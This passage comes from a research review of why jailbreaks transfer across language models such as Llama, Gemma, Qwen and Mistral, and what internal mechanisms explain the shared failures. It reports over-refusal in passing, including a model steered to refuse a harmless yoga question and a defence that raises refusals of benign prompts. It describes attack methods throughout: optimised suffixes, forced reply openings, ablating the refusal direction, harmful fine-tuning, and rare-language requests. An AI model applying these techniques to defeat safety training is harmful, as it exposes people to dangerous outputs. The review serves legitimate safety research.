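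The most surprising result is that suffixes did not transfer even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, which come from the same developer and generation. This is limited evidence against shared weaknesses, because suffixes optimised directly on the 13B model raised its ASR by only 4 points on average. A suffix that barely works on the model it was optimised on has little effect to transfer, so the result mostly shows that the search was weak against these models. It doesn't show whether a stronger attack on one would have worked on the other.

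### Twenty models and 10,329 inputs

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, separated how well a jailbreak works on its source model from how similar the source and target models are. They tested seven Llama models, seven Gemma models and six Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, all from StrongREJECT, to make 10,329 inputs. Each model answered each input ten times at a temperature of 0.6, giving about two million responses. GPT-4o-mini, following the StrongREJECT instructions, scored every response from 0 for a safe or irrelevant answer to 1 for a fully helpful and harmful one.

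Angell and colleagues summarise the ten scores by their mean, which they call jailbreak strength, and their maximum, which they call jailbreak success. If a model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. They used strength for the source model and success for the target model, and counted the target as broken if any of its ten answers scored at least 0.5.

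The choice matters because responses to the same input vary widely. For nearly one input in five, the scores of the ten responses ranged from 0 to 1. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) said that ten responses were "nowhere near enough", because some harmful answers appear only once in thousands of attempts.

To measure representation similarity, Angell and colleagues passed 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded its internal activations at the last token of each prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is

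m = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model).

If the models share n of the 100 neighbours for a typical prompt, m is about n / (200 − n). A similarity of 0.28 therefore means about 44 shared neighbours and 0.42 about 59, whereas two random lists would share one. The measure works for models with different tokenizers and different numbers of activations because it depends only on which prompts lie close together. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts, so the models' refusals did not affect the measure.

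The last measure, transfer AUROC, is the probability that a random input that breaks the target model was stronger on the source model than a random input that does not break the target. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROCs for the two directions of transfer because the similarity of two models is the same in both directions.

AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs jailbreak the source equally well and the rest have no effect on it. If only 100 inputs break the target, all of them among those 1,000, the AUROC is about 0.95, although only one in ten of the source's jailbreaks has transferred. With a high AUROC, an attacker could use the source to decide what to try first, but most of those attempts may still fail.

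### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other, though Angell called the overall correlation loose. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity looked sufficient for good prediction but not necessary.

Few pairs support the first half of that finding. The plot by Angell and colleagues covers similarities from 0.15 to 0.6, but they rarely saw one above 0.5. With so few highly similar pairs, the absence of one that transferred poorly could be due to chance. They also count each pair twice, once in each direction, to reach 380. Both measures are symmetric, so the 20 models make only 190 distinct pairs, and these are not independent because each model appears in 19 of them.

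The correlation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. Only six of the 20 models are that large: three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, one Gemma model and two Qwen models. They make 15 pairs, so a couple of unusual models could change the slope considerably.

Angell and colleagues measured similarity using activations from 80% of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. Choosing the depth on the same data probably makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would be on new models.

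### Inputs that are strong against every model

Some jailbreaks work on most models and others on almost none, which can produce a high AUROC even when two models have no more in common with each other than with other models. Differences in prompt difficulty cause the same problem. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs use a good strategy, with a strength of 0.6 on any source model and a 60% chance of breaking any target model. The other 8,000 have a strength of 0.05 and a 5% chance. Every pair of models then has an AUROC of about 0.83, even if their failures are otherwise unrelated. This could explain why some dissimilar pairs had high AUROCs.

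It would not explain why the AUROC rises with similarity, because the AUROC in this example is the same for every pair. Differences in ability might explain the rise. A model with half a billion parameters may be unable to decode a disguised request or keep up a long role-play, so attacks that work on large models fail on it. It may also group harmless prompts differently from a large model. Pairs of capable models would then have higher similarity and higher AUROCs without similarity causing the transfer.

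The 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. Its explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But persona attacks were also the most successful kind overall, according to Angell, and ciphers sometimes failed because the model misread the request. Persona attacks may therefore transfer more often partly because they are stronger.

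Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found evidence that some attacks are simply stronger than others in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each JailbreakBench request, and tested every suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Adding the identity of the request and the suffix raised this to between 61% and 79%. Some suffixes worked on many requests, and some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. A few suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others.

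Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. They describe the Llama model as the better aligned of the two, and it was also much harder to break with its own suffixes. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain a difference between them, and averaging the two AUROCs hides any such difference. An attacker would want to know which model is the better source of suffixes, which requires a separate figure for each direction.

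A fairer test would compare each input's strength on the source model with its average strength on the 18 models outside the pair, much as the adjusted kappa compares two models with a larger pool. If similar models still shared more failures than this average predicts, they would have something particular in common. A security assessment should still keep the inputs that work on nearly every model, even though they don't reveal a similarity specific to any two models.

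### Pairs from the same family

Of the 190 pairs, 57 combine two models from one family and 133 combine models from different companies. In Angell's plot, the pairs from different families were less similar. A developer often trains its models on the same data or trains a small one to imitate a large one, so shared origins could produce both the similarity and the transfer.

Because Llama, Mistral and Gemma come from different companies, the 133 cross-company pairs matter most here. If the correlation held among those pairs alone, similarity would provide information beyond who made the models. If it disappeared, the main finding would be that models from the same company share weaknesses, which the failures common to three Gemma models already suggested. The 2025 paper does not separate these pairs from same-company pairs, and its plots combine the two.

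Similarity on harmless prompts could also miss differences that matter for safety. An audience member at the talk proposed comparing a Llama model before and after refusal training. The two versions would place harmless prompts in almost the same positions but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell agreed that this was possible, but argued that a correlation found with harmless prompts was the stronger result because the measure was less directly related to refusals.

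All 20 models had gone through safety training, so the sample contained no pair of similar models in which one had its safety training removed. The rule that highly similar models never had low AUROCs may therefore hold for ordinary chat models but fail for such pairs.

### Making two models more alike

A correlation cannot show whether similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity. They used a form of distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. The training data also included the student's own refusals, but none of the other model's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks. In all three experiments, the two models came from different families.

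| Model being imitated | Student | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | from 0.28 to 0.42 |

Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. In a control experiment, distilling one Llama model into another hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already similar. In all three cross-family experiments, inputs that worked well on the student had a higher average success on the model it imitated after the student's training than before. The gain was small for the smallest student and largest for Qwen 2.5 14B.

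Unlike the correlation, this result cannot be explained by common ancestry. The students kept their original architecture and pretraining, and only some later training on harmless text changed, yet their jailbreaks transferred better to another company's model. The result may also help explain the early success of Zou's group against GPT-3.5. The group's source model, Vicuna, had learned to chat from users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it already imitated one of the targets, though the group had not chosen it for that reason.

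However, the gain on the StrongREJECT inputs could only come from a change in which inputs counted as strong on the student, because the inputs and the imitated model stayed the same. Suppose 100 inputs are strong on the student, and 40 of them also break the imitated model. If the student learns to resist 30 of the other 60, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 57% (40 out of 70), even though the same 40 inputs succeed.

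In one experiment, a well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B before distillation, while Llama 3.1 8B usually refused it. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to it too. Angell presented this as a safety benefit and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one jailbreak. The result still supports the idea that Qwen came to share some of Llama's behaviour under attack, in this case its resistance.

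A second test is more informative about attacks because it generated new ones. Angell and colleagues optimised suffixes against each student before and after distillation, and those from the distilled student transferred better in all three pairs. Greater similarity might explain this, or the distilled student might have become harder to break, which would fit Ball and colleagues' finding that suffixes from a stricter source transferred better.

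Training the student on harmless answers from a third, unrelated model could help separate these explanations. If its attacks then transferred just as well to the original target, the improvement would have come from the extra training, not from greater similarity to the target. When an audience member asked whether fine-tuning alone might have caused the added resistance, Angell said the evidence was not enough to distinguish the possibilities. With only three pairs and one training configuration, the experiments make it more plausible that similarity plays a causal role, but they don't measure how large that role is.

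### Why images behaved differently

A larger set of negative results comes from models that accept pictures as well as text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested attacks on more than 40 of them, including some built on Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They optimised an image so that a model would comply with harmful requests sent with it. The image always worked on the model it was optimised against and hardly ever on any other. This held even when the two models shared a language model or an image-processing component. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

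In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, image jailbreaks transferred only between near-copies of the same model. They optimised an image against one of four models that had started from identical parameters and had overlapping training data. The image raised the other three models' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. Attacking eight near-copies of a target together nearly always gave strong transfer to the target, but not when the target was trained in two stages and the others in one.

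Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later proposed a reason why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models when text jailbreaks succeed. Every language model receives the same words, but each vision-language model uses its own component to convert images into internal activations. An optimised image therefore acts more like a direct change to one model's activations than like a shared input.

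They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's list of activations for input x and w contains the weights that turn them into an output. The second uses activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so any change to x affects both outputs equally and every attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ to each network's activations, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, which generally differ.

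If Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network, the effect of δ on the second network is on average about √(2 / πH) times as large as on the first, where H is the number of activations at each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, H is 4,096, so the effect on the second network is about 1.2% as large, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

Experiments fit the explanation. Gupta and colleagues optimised sets of numbers that are fed directly into a language model in place of words. These jailbroke the model they were optimised against but almost never another. They then optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from the main collection in Schaeffer's study and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign of stronger transfer between models built on the same family of language models. The later version, *Understanding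 Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that aligning the models' representations restores the transfer of image attacks. The failure of image attacks to transfer is therefore weak evidence about text jailbreaks, but it does show that models can behave alike without sharing every weakness.

The two networks also show what representation similarity can and can't predict. Rotating the activations leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so Angell and colleagues' measure would give the rotated pair a similarity of 1, even though an attack on the activations would not transfer. If Q also stretched the activations in some directions, the nearest neighbours would change and the measured similarity could be low, but every text jailbreak would still transfer. In theory, then, text jailbreaks transfer only if the models respond alike, but the models don't have to represent prompts alike.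 This is another possible reason some dissimilar pairs had high AUROCs.

### The missing Mistral models

Angell and colleagues tested no Mistral models, so of the three pairings, their results cover only Llama–Gemma. Ball and colleagues didn't test any either. The closest evidence on text comes from Meade's study, which tested OpenChat 3.5 and Starling, both descended from Mistral 7B. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco failed to transfer to either model, but developers other than Mistral had retrained both, and a weak suffix may fail for reasons unrelated to Mistral.

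Jailbreaks may well transfer less easily from Mistral to Llama and Gemma than in the other direction. In the small StrongREJECT test described earlier, a role-play jailbreak made Mistral models much more harmful but hardly affected the Llama and Gemma models. Jailbreaks developed on Llama or Gemma look more likely to work on Mistral, if the pattern that Ball and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen also holds for Mistral.

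A role-play jailbreak that works on models from more than one company may still fail on some families. The one that worked so well on Qwen 2.5 7B was very effective against only a few of the other 19 models. Angell recalled that these included the Gemma 2 models and that Llama 3.1 8B resisted it. Adding one Mistral model to the 20 would create 20 new pairs, 14 of them with a Llama or Gemma model, and would show which of those two families the Mistral model resembles under attack.

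## What inside the models could make them fail alike?

Transfer tests show whether a jailbreak works on several models, but not why. Research on the models' internals offers three candidate causes, all of which can be present in one model. Safety training may change little beyond the first words of a reply. The signal to refuse may lie mostly along one direction in a model's activations. Or a model may represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it.

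### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Each token in a reply depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" is likely to continue as a refusal, and one that begins to answer is likely to keep answering. Training could therefore produce refusals just by making a few opening words more probable. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment and present evidence for it in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

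On the 330 harmful requests of a suite called HEx-PHI, 96.1% of Llama's replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of Gemma's with "I am unable". To see how far into a reply the effect of training reaches, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to these requests and compared each instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version, token by token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two versions' probabilities for the next token v differ at a given position:

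D = Σ P_tuned(v) · ln[P_tuned(v) / P_pretrained(v)], summed over all tokens v.

The divergence D between the tuned and pretrained versions of a model is 0 when both assign the same probabilities to every possible next token. If refusing and answering are the only possible continuations, and the tuned version gives refusal a probability of 0.99 at the first token while the pretrained version gives it 0.10, D is about 2.2. If the tuned version later gives the next step of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the pretrained version gives it 0.6, D is only 0.02. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

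The usual training methods make this outcome likely. The example refusals that people write start at the first word of the reply, not halfway through a harmful answer. Preference training scores replies that the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training does little to change what would follow one.

Experiments support the idea that the opening of a reply determines whether the model refuses. Llama 2 7B normally refused almost all the HEx-PHI requests, but it gave harmful answers to 42% when its reply had to start with five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57% with 40 tokens. Qi and colleagues then trained it further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. Afterwards, forced openings succeeded less than 5% of the time. The success rate of GCG suffixes on AdvBench fell from 66% to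 19%, and the success rate of attacks that vary the decoding settings fell from 55% to 11% on HEx-PHI. The three attacks look different, but they therefore seem to exploit the same property of Llama 2, at least in part. Some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than the form of the examples, since the comparison is with the original model.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 100 harmful examples, which raised the ASR from under 2% to 89% for Llama and 82% for Gemma. When they added a penalty that mainly kept each model's probabilities for the first five tokens from changing, the rates were only 4.6% and 1.9%. But harmless training affected the models differently. Learning to summarise conversations raised Llama's ASR to 23% and left Gemma's at 2%.

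Shallow alignment predicts that models will reliably refuse plain requests but fail against the same classes of attack, those that get the model past the opening of its reply without a refusal. In 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reported that supplying the opening of a reply works consistently against all major current open-weight models. Shallow alignment doesn't predict that the same attack text will work on every model. An input that changes Llama's first words may leave Gemma's unchanged, and many GCG suffixes failed to transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2. Mistral may fit the pattern less well. Qi and colleagues did not test it, and Chae, Jin and Kim found that Mistral 7B tends to refuse later in its reply than Llama 3.1 8B.

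Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with standard direct preference optimisation on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between token positions 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models trained in stages also resisted forced openings better.

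*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite and puts an explicit decision at the start. Its models first assess what the user wants, then write down whether they will comply or refuse, and then reply. Training on this format raised the average share of safe outcomes on five multi-turn benchmarks from 60% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3 8B. It also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, from 10% to 20% and from 7% to 26% respectively. Forcing the models to write a decision to refuse led to a safe reply every time, even before this training, which is further evidence that the start of a reply controls the rest.

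### A direction that carries refusal

A model keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the list just before the model began its reply, for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They defined a candidate refusal direction at each layer as a difference of means:

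r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

If the list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0), because only the first number's average would differ between the groups. For each model, Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that affected refusal most.

The evidence that r affects refusal comes from changing it, since any two groups of prompts with different average activations have such a direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the part of the activations that lies along r, the models largely stopped refusing the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The result held for 13 models from the Llama,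 Gemma, Qwen and Yi families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, but they tested no Mistral model. Removing the direction hardly changed most scores on general ability tests, so the loss of refusals did not come from general damage to the models.

If refusal depends on one signal, any attack that weakens the signal should work, and models should fail most on requests that produce a weak signal. Arditi and colleagues examined one successful adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the signal to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and with the suffix present, the eight heads that contributed most to the signal drew less on the request and more on the suffix. This is a plausible account of how such suffixes work, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

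Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues showing that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, though steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports signs of two separate mechanisms in Gemma 2 9B, one that produces safety warnings and one that produces evasive deflections. No single component seems to be responsible either. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) tested individual attention heads in several model families and found none that could restore refusal on its own.

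### Where the families differ

The most effective direction appears at different depths in different models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for the layer where removing a similar direction reduced refusal most. Their results are in the last three rows of the table, and the other rows come from Arditi and colleagues.

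| Model | Layer | Total layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 32 | 44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 | 40 | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 | 80 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 42 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 28 | 54% |

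The layer is about a third of the way through the network in the Llama 3 and 3.1 models and about halfway through in the Gemma models. But across the three Llama 2 models its position ranges from 26% to 65%, a wider spread than the gap between those two groups. Depth alone is therefore weak evidence of whether two models are related.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in the attention heads. The five heads most closely associated with refusal were in the last fifth of the network in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but spread from 12% to 60% of the way through Gemma 2 9B. Adding the refusal direction also increased refusals most in Llama and least in Gemma. Son and colleagues measured versions of the models that they had trained further to refuse, so the original models may differ.

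Llama 2 also has some protection that removing the direction does not disable. After the removal, Llama 2 7B complied with 80% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 23% with Meta's default system prompt, which stresses safety. Qwen 7B complied with 75% to 79% whether it had no system prompt, its own or Llama's.

Models can also differ in what triggers the signal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured how much of the full effect on refusal this reproduced. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model from Ai2, swapping a set of directions that represent moral content reproduced 24% of the full effect on refusal and 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 85% and 79%. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow cue of harm,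 while Llama's seem to draw on moral content more broadly.

This could make the two models fail on different requests even though each has a refusal direction. A request with harmful intent but innocent wording should get past OLMo more easily than Llama, and the models' behaviour is consistent with this. Llama refused nine out of ten requests that were harmful because of the user's intent, while OLMo refused about 17% of the most severe ones. The samples are small, with 42 pairs of requests for OLMo and 36 or fewer for Llama, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't test any Gemma or Mistral models.

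### Moving a direction between models

Researchers can't compare refusal directions from two models number by number, because each model arranges its activations differently. To get around this, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, gave two models the same prompts and calculated the rotation that best aligned their activations. They rotated the refusal directions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into models with other designs: Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6, which process text without attention, and Zamba2, which combines attention with Falcon-Mamba's method. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent before and after they removed the rotated direction, and after they removed a random direction put through the same rotation.

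| Model receiving the direction | Source | Before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba component | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention component | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

Removing directions borrowed from other models had as much effect on Falcon-Mamba as removing its own, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.5%. The random control matters most for RWKV-6, where removing an arbitrary direction already raised the ASR to 32.3%. More than half of RWKV-6's increase could therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

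Bosco and Srinivasan did not rotate a direction from Llama into Mistral, and they did not test Gemma. Since the Llama direction and the Mistral direction both control refusal in Falcon-Mamba, the two probably correspond to some extent. But this inference is loose, because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with a third can have a cosine as low as 0.28 with each other (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

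Bosco and Srinivasan go too far when they argue that a rotation proves the models share a representation because it can only turn a space, not reshape it. For any two directions, some rotation will turn one into the other. They also fitted the rotation on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the best fit would tend to line up this contrast in the two models whatever else differed. In one control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, and a harm detector moved from one model to the other then performed worse than chance. But mismatching the prompts can also destroy the contrast between harmful and harmless, so the control doesn't settle whether the models share a representation. Fitting the rotation on harmless prompts alone would be a stricter test.

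### Harm that registers without a refusal

A model may answer a harmful request because it failed to recognise the harm, or because its activations marked the request as harmful but didn't produce a refusal. Aziz and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in 23 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages, but only 43.9% in six languages with little text online. They refused fewer than 10% of harmless requests in those six languages, so they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently.

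Aziz and colleagues calculated a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the ten major languages and scored every other request by its position along that direction. In the rarer languages, the scores were lower overall but still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused. Suppose that in English, harmful requests average 8, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses above 5. If the averages in another language are 4 and −1, the two groups are almost as far apart, but most harmful requests score below 5, so the model doesn't refuse them.

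Adding the direction brought back many refusals, and the rarer languages needed more of it, as this account predicts. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that decided from the activations when to add the direction. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, this method raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across the six languages to 67%. The table shows the original refusal rates in percent and what went wrong when the models still didn't refuse a harmful request.

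| Model | Ten major languages | Six rarer languages | Amharic | Burmese | Classifier missed the harm | Direction added, still no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 40.2 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 54.9 | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 4.4 | 29.5 | 32.2 | 67.8 |

If models fail because of a gap between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them, they should fail together on inputs unlike those in their safety training. The results partly support this. All three models became less safe in the rarer languages. Llama and Qwen did worst in Amharic, but Gemma did worst in Burmese and refused most of the Amharic requests. Most of Gemma's remaining failures come from requests that the classifier did not identify as harmful, while most of Qwen's persisted even after the direction was present to trigger a refusal.

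However, these are refusal rates, and a model that understands little Amharic may comply but give a useless answer, so the gap overstates the danger by an unknown amount.

The same gap may explain some jailbreaks in English. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and the harmfulness signal could persist when a jailbreak suppressed the refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports something similar within a single reply. As a model continues a harmful answer, its activations at the latest word reveal little about the harm. But if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the activations at that marker separate harmful from harmless replies, and more clearly as the reply gets longer. Shallow alignment may therefore be partly a failure to use information the model still has.

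### Common knowledge of harm or a common flaw?

Any chat model that refuses selectively has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the directions for harmful requests and for the decision to refuse had cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 in five models. If the direction mostly marks harm, finding one in Llama, Gemma and Qwen shows that all three recognize harmful requests, which is not a weakness.

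Son and colleagues provide evidence that the direction represents more than harm. They compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of harmless questions the model cannot answer, such as those about things that don't exist. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.79 in Llama and Qwen and 0.71 in Gemma. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity because they come from the layer where the two directions agreed best, but part of the signal does seem to represent refusal itself.

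A direction that separates two groups well may not control what a model does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared six ways of finding a direction for refusals of factual questions in a small Qwen model. One of the resulting directions separated the groups as well as any other, but altering it had the least effect. Similar geometry in two models is therefore weak evidence of a common cause unless altering the directions has similar effects in both.

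Two models can fail for the same reason but on different requests. Suppose each model refuses when an internal harm score passes a threshold, and each complies with 20 of 100 jailbroken requests because the scores for those requests are too low. If the scores are normally distributed and unrelated between the models, both models will comply with about 4 of the same requests. That number rises to about 9 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and about 15 if the correlation is 0.9, giving kappas of roughly 0.3 and 0.7. In all three cases, both models would have a refusal direction, and removing it would have the same effect. To tell which case applies to Llama, Mistral and Gemma, researchers would have to compare the models' scores on each jailbroken request.

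## Does the likeness come from training data, method or architecture?

Knowing that two models have similar mechanisms isn't enough to establish how those mechanisms arose. Which models we should expect to fail alike depends on whether the likeness comes from training data, method or architecture.

| Origin | Which models should resemble each other |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Models that learned from similar text, even before any safety training |
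| Safety data (the examples that teach refusal) | Models tuned on the same examples, or on each other's answers, whatever they were built on |
| Training method | All models trained in the same way, mainly in the kinds of attack that work on them |
| Architecture | Models with the same network design, whatever their data |
| Chance during pretraining | Only models built from the same pretraining run |

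The effect of architecture is hard to test with Llama, Mistral and Gemma because all three are transformers with similar designs. Architecture could contribute to failures they share, but it probably doesn't explain large gaps between them. Bosco and Srinivasan moved refusal directions into models without attention, which also suggests that this mechanism doesn't depend on the transformer design.

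### Two causes in the training method

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails, and both would apply to any company that trains models in the usual way.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* proposes competing objectives as one reason that safety training fails. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or writing a very improbable continuation.

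The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may learn to read an encoding or a rare language without seeing a refusal in it.

A standard result about preference training shows how both could work. Suppose a developer maximises the reward score minus β times the model's divergence from its earlier version, and every compliant answer scores r_c and every refusal r_r. The ideal result is then

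odds of complying after training = odds before training × e^((r_c − r_r) / β).

If the earlier version complies with odds of 9 to 1 and the exponent is −5, the trained model complies about 6% of the time. A jailbreak that makes compliance a much more natural continuation, raising the earlier version's odds to 999 to 1, increases the trained model's compliance to 87% even though the reward scores are the same. This corresponds to competing objectives. In mismatched generalisation, the request comes in a form for which training taught no preference, so the exponent is 0 and compliance returns to the earlier version's 90%. These figures assume ideal training, which real training only approximates.

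Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, most based on these two ideas, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the two companies' own safety testing. For every prompt, at least one method worked on each model. With GPT-4, instructions that discouraged refusal worked on 25% of the prompts, while the opposite instructions worked on none. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to interpret encoded requests, but GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. A gap in safety training therefore leads to a shared failure only among models that can interpret the input.

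GPT-4 and Claude were often vulnerable to different attacks. Of the attacks that Wei and colleagues ran on both models, eight worked on at least half of the prompts with GPT-4, and four of those eight never worked on Claude. One popular role-play jailbreak succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in that format. The common training method seems to leave every model vulnerable to some attacks, while each company's safety data affects which ones.

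The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data. Attacks designed around these causes worked, but possibly for other reasons. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis.

A later paper, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argues that the loss function in direct preference optimisation is poorly suited to learning refusals. It reports that models resist jailbreaks much better with a different objective, which includes training them to refuse even after an unsafe answer has begun. If this is right, models from different companies could share a weakness because both were trained with direct preference optimisation.

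### Refusals before safety training

The result of the formula above depends partly on how readily the model complied beforehand. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, already differ in how readily they comply.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the first Llama 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

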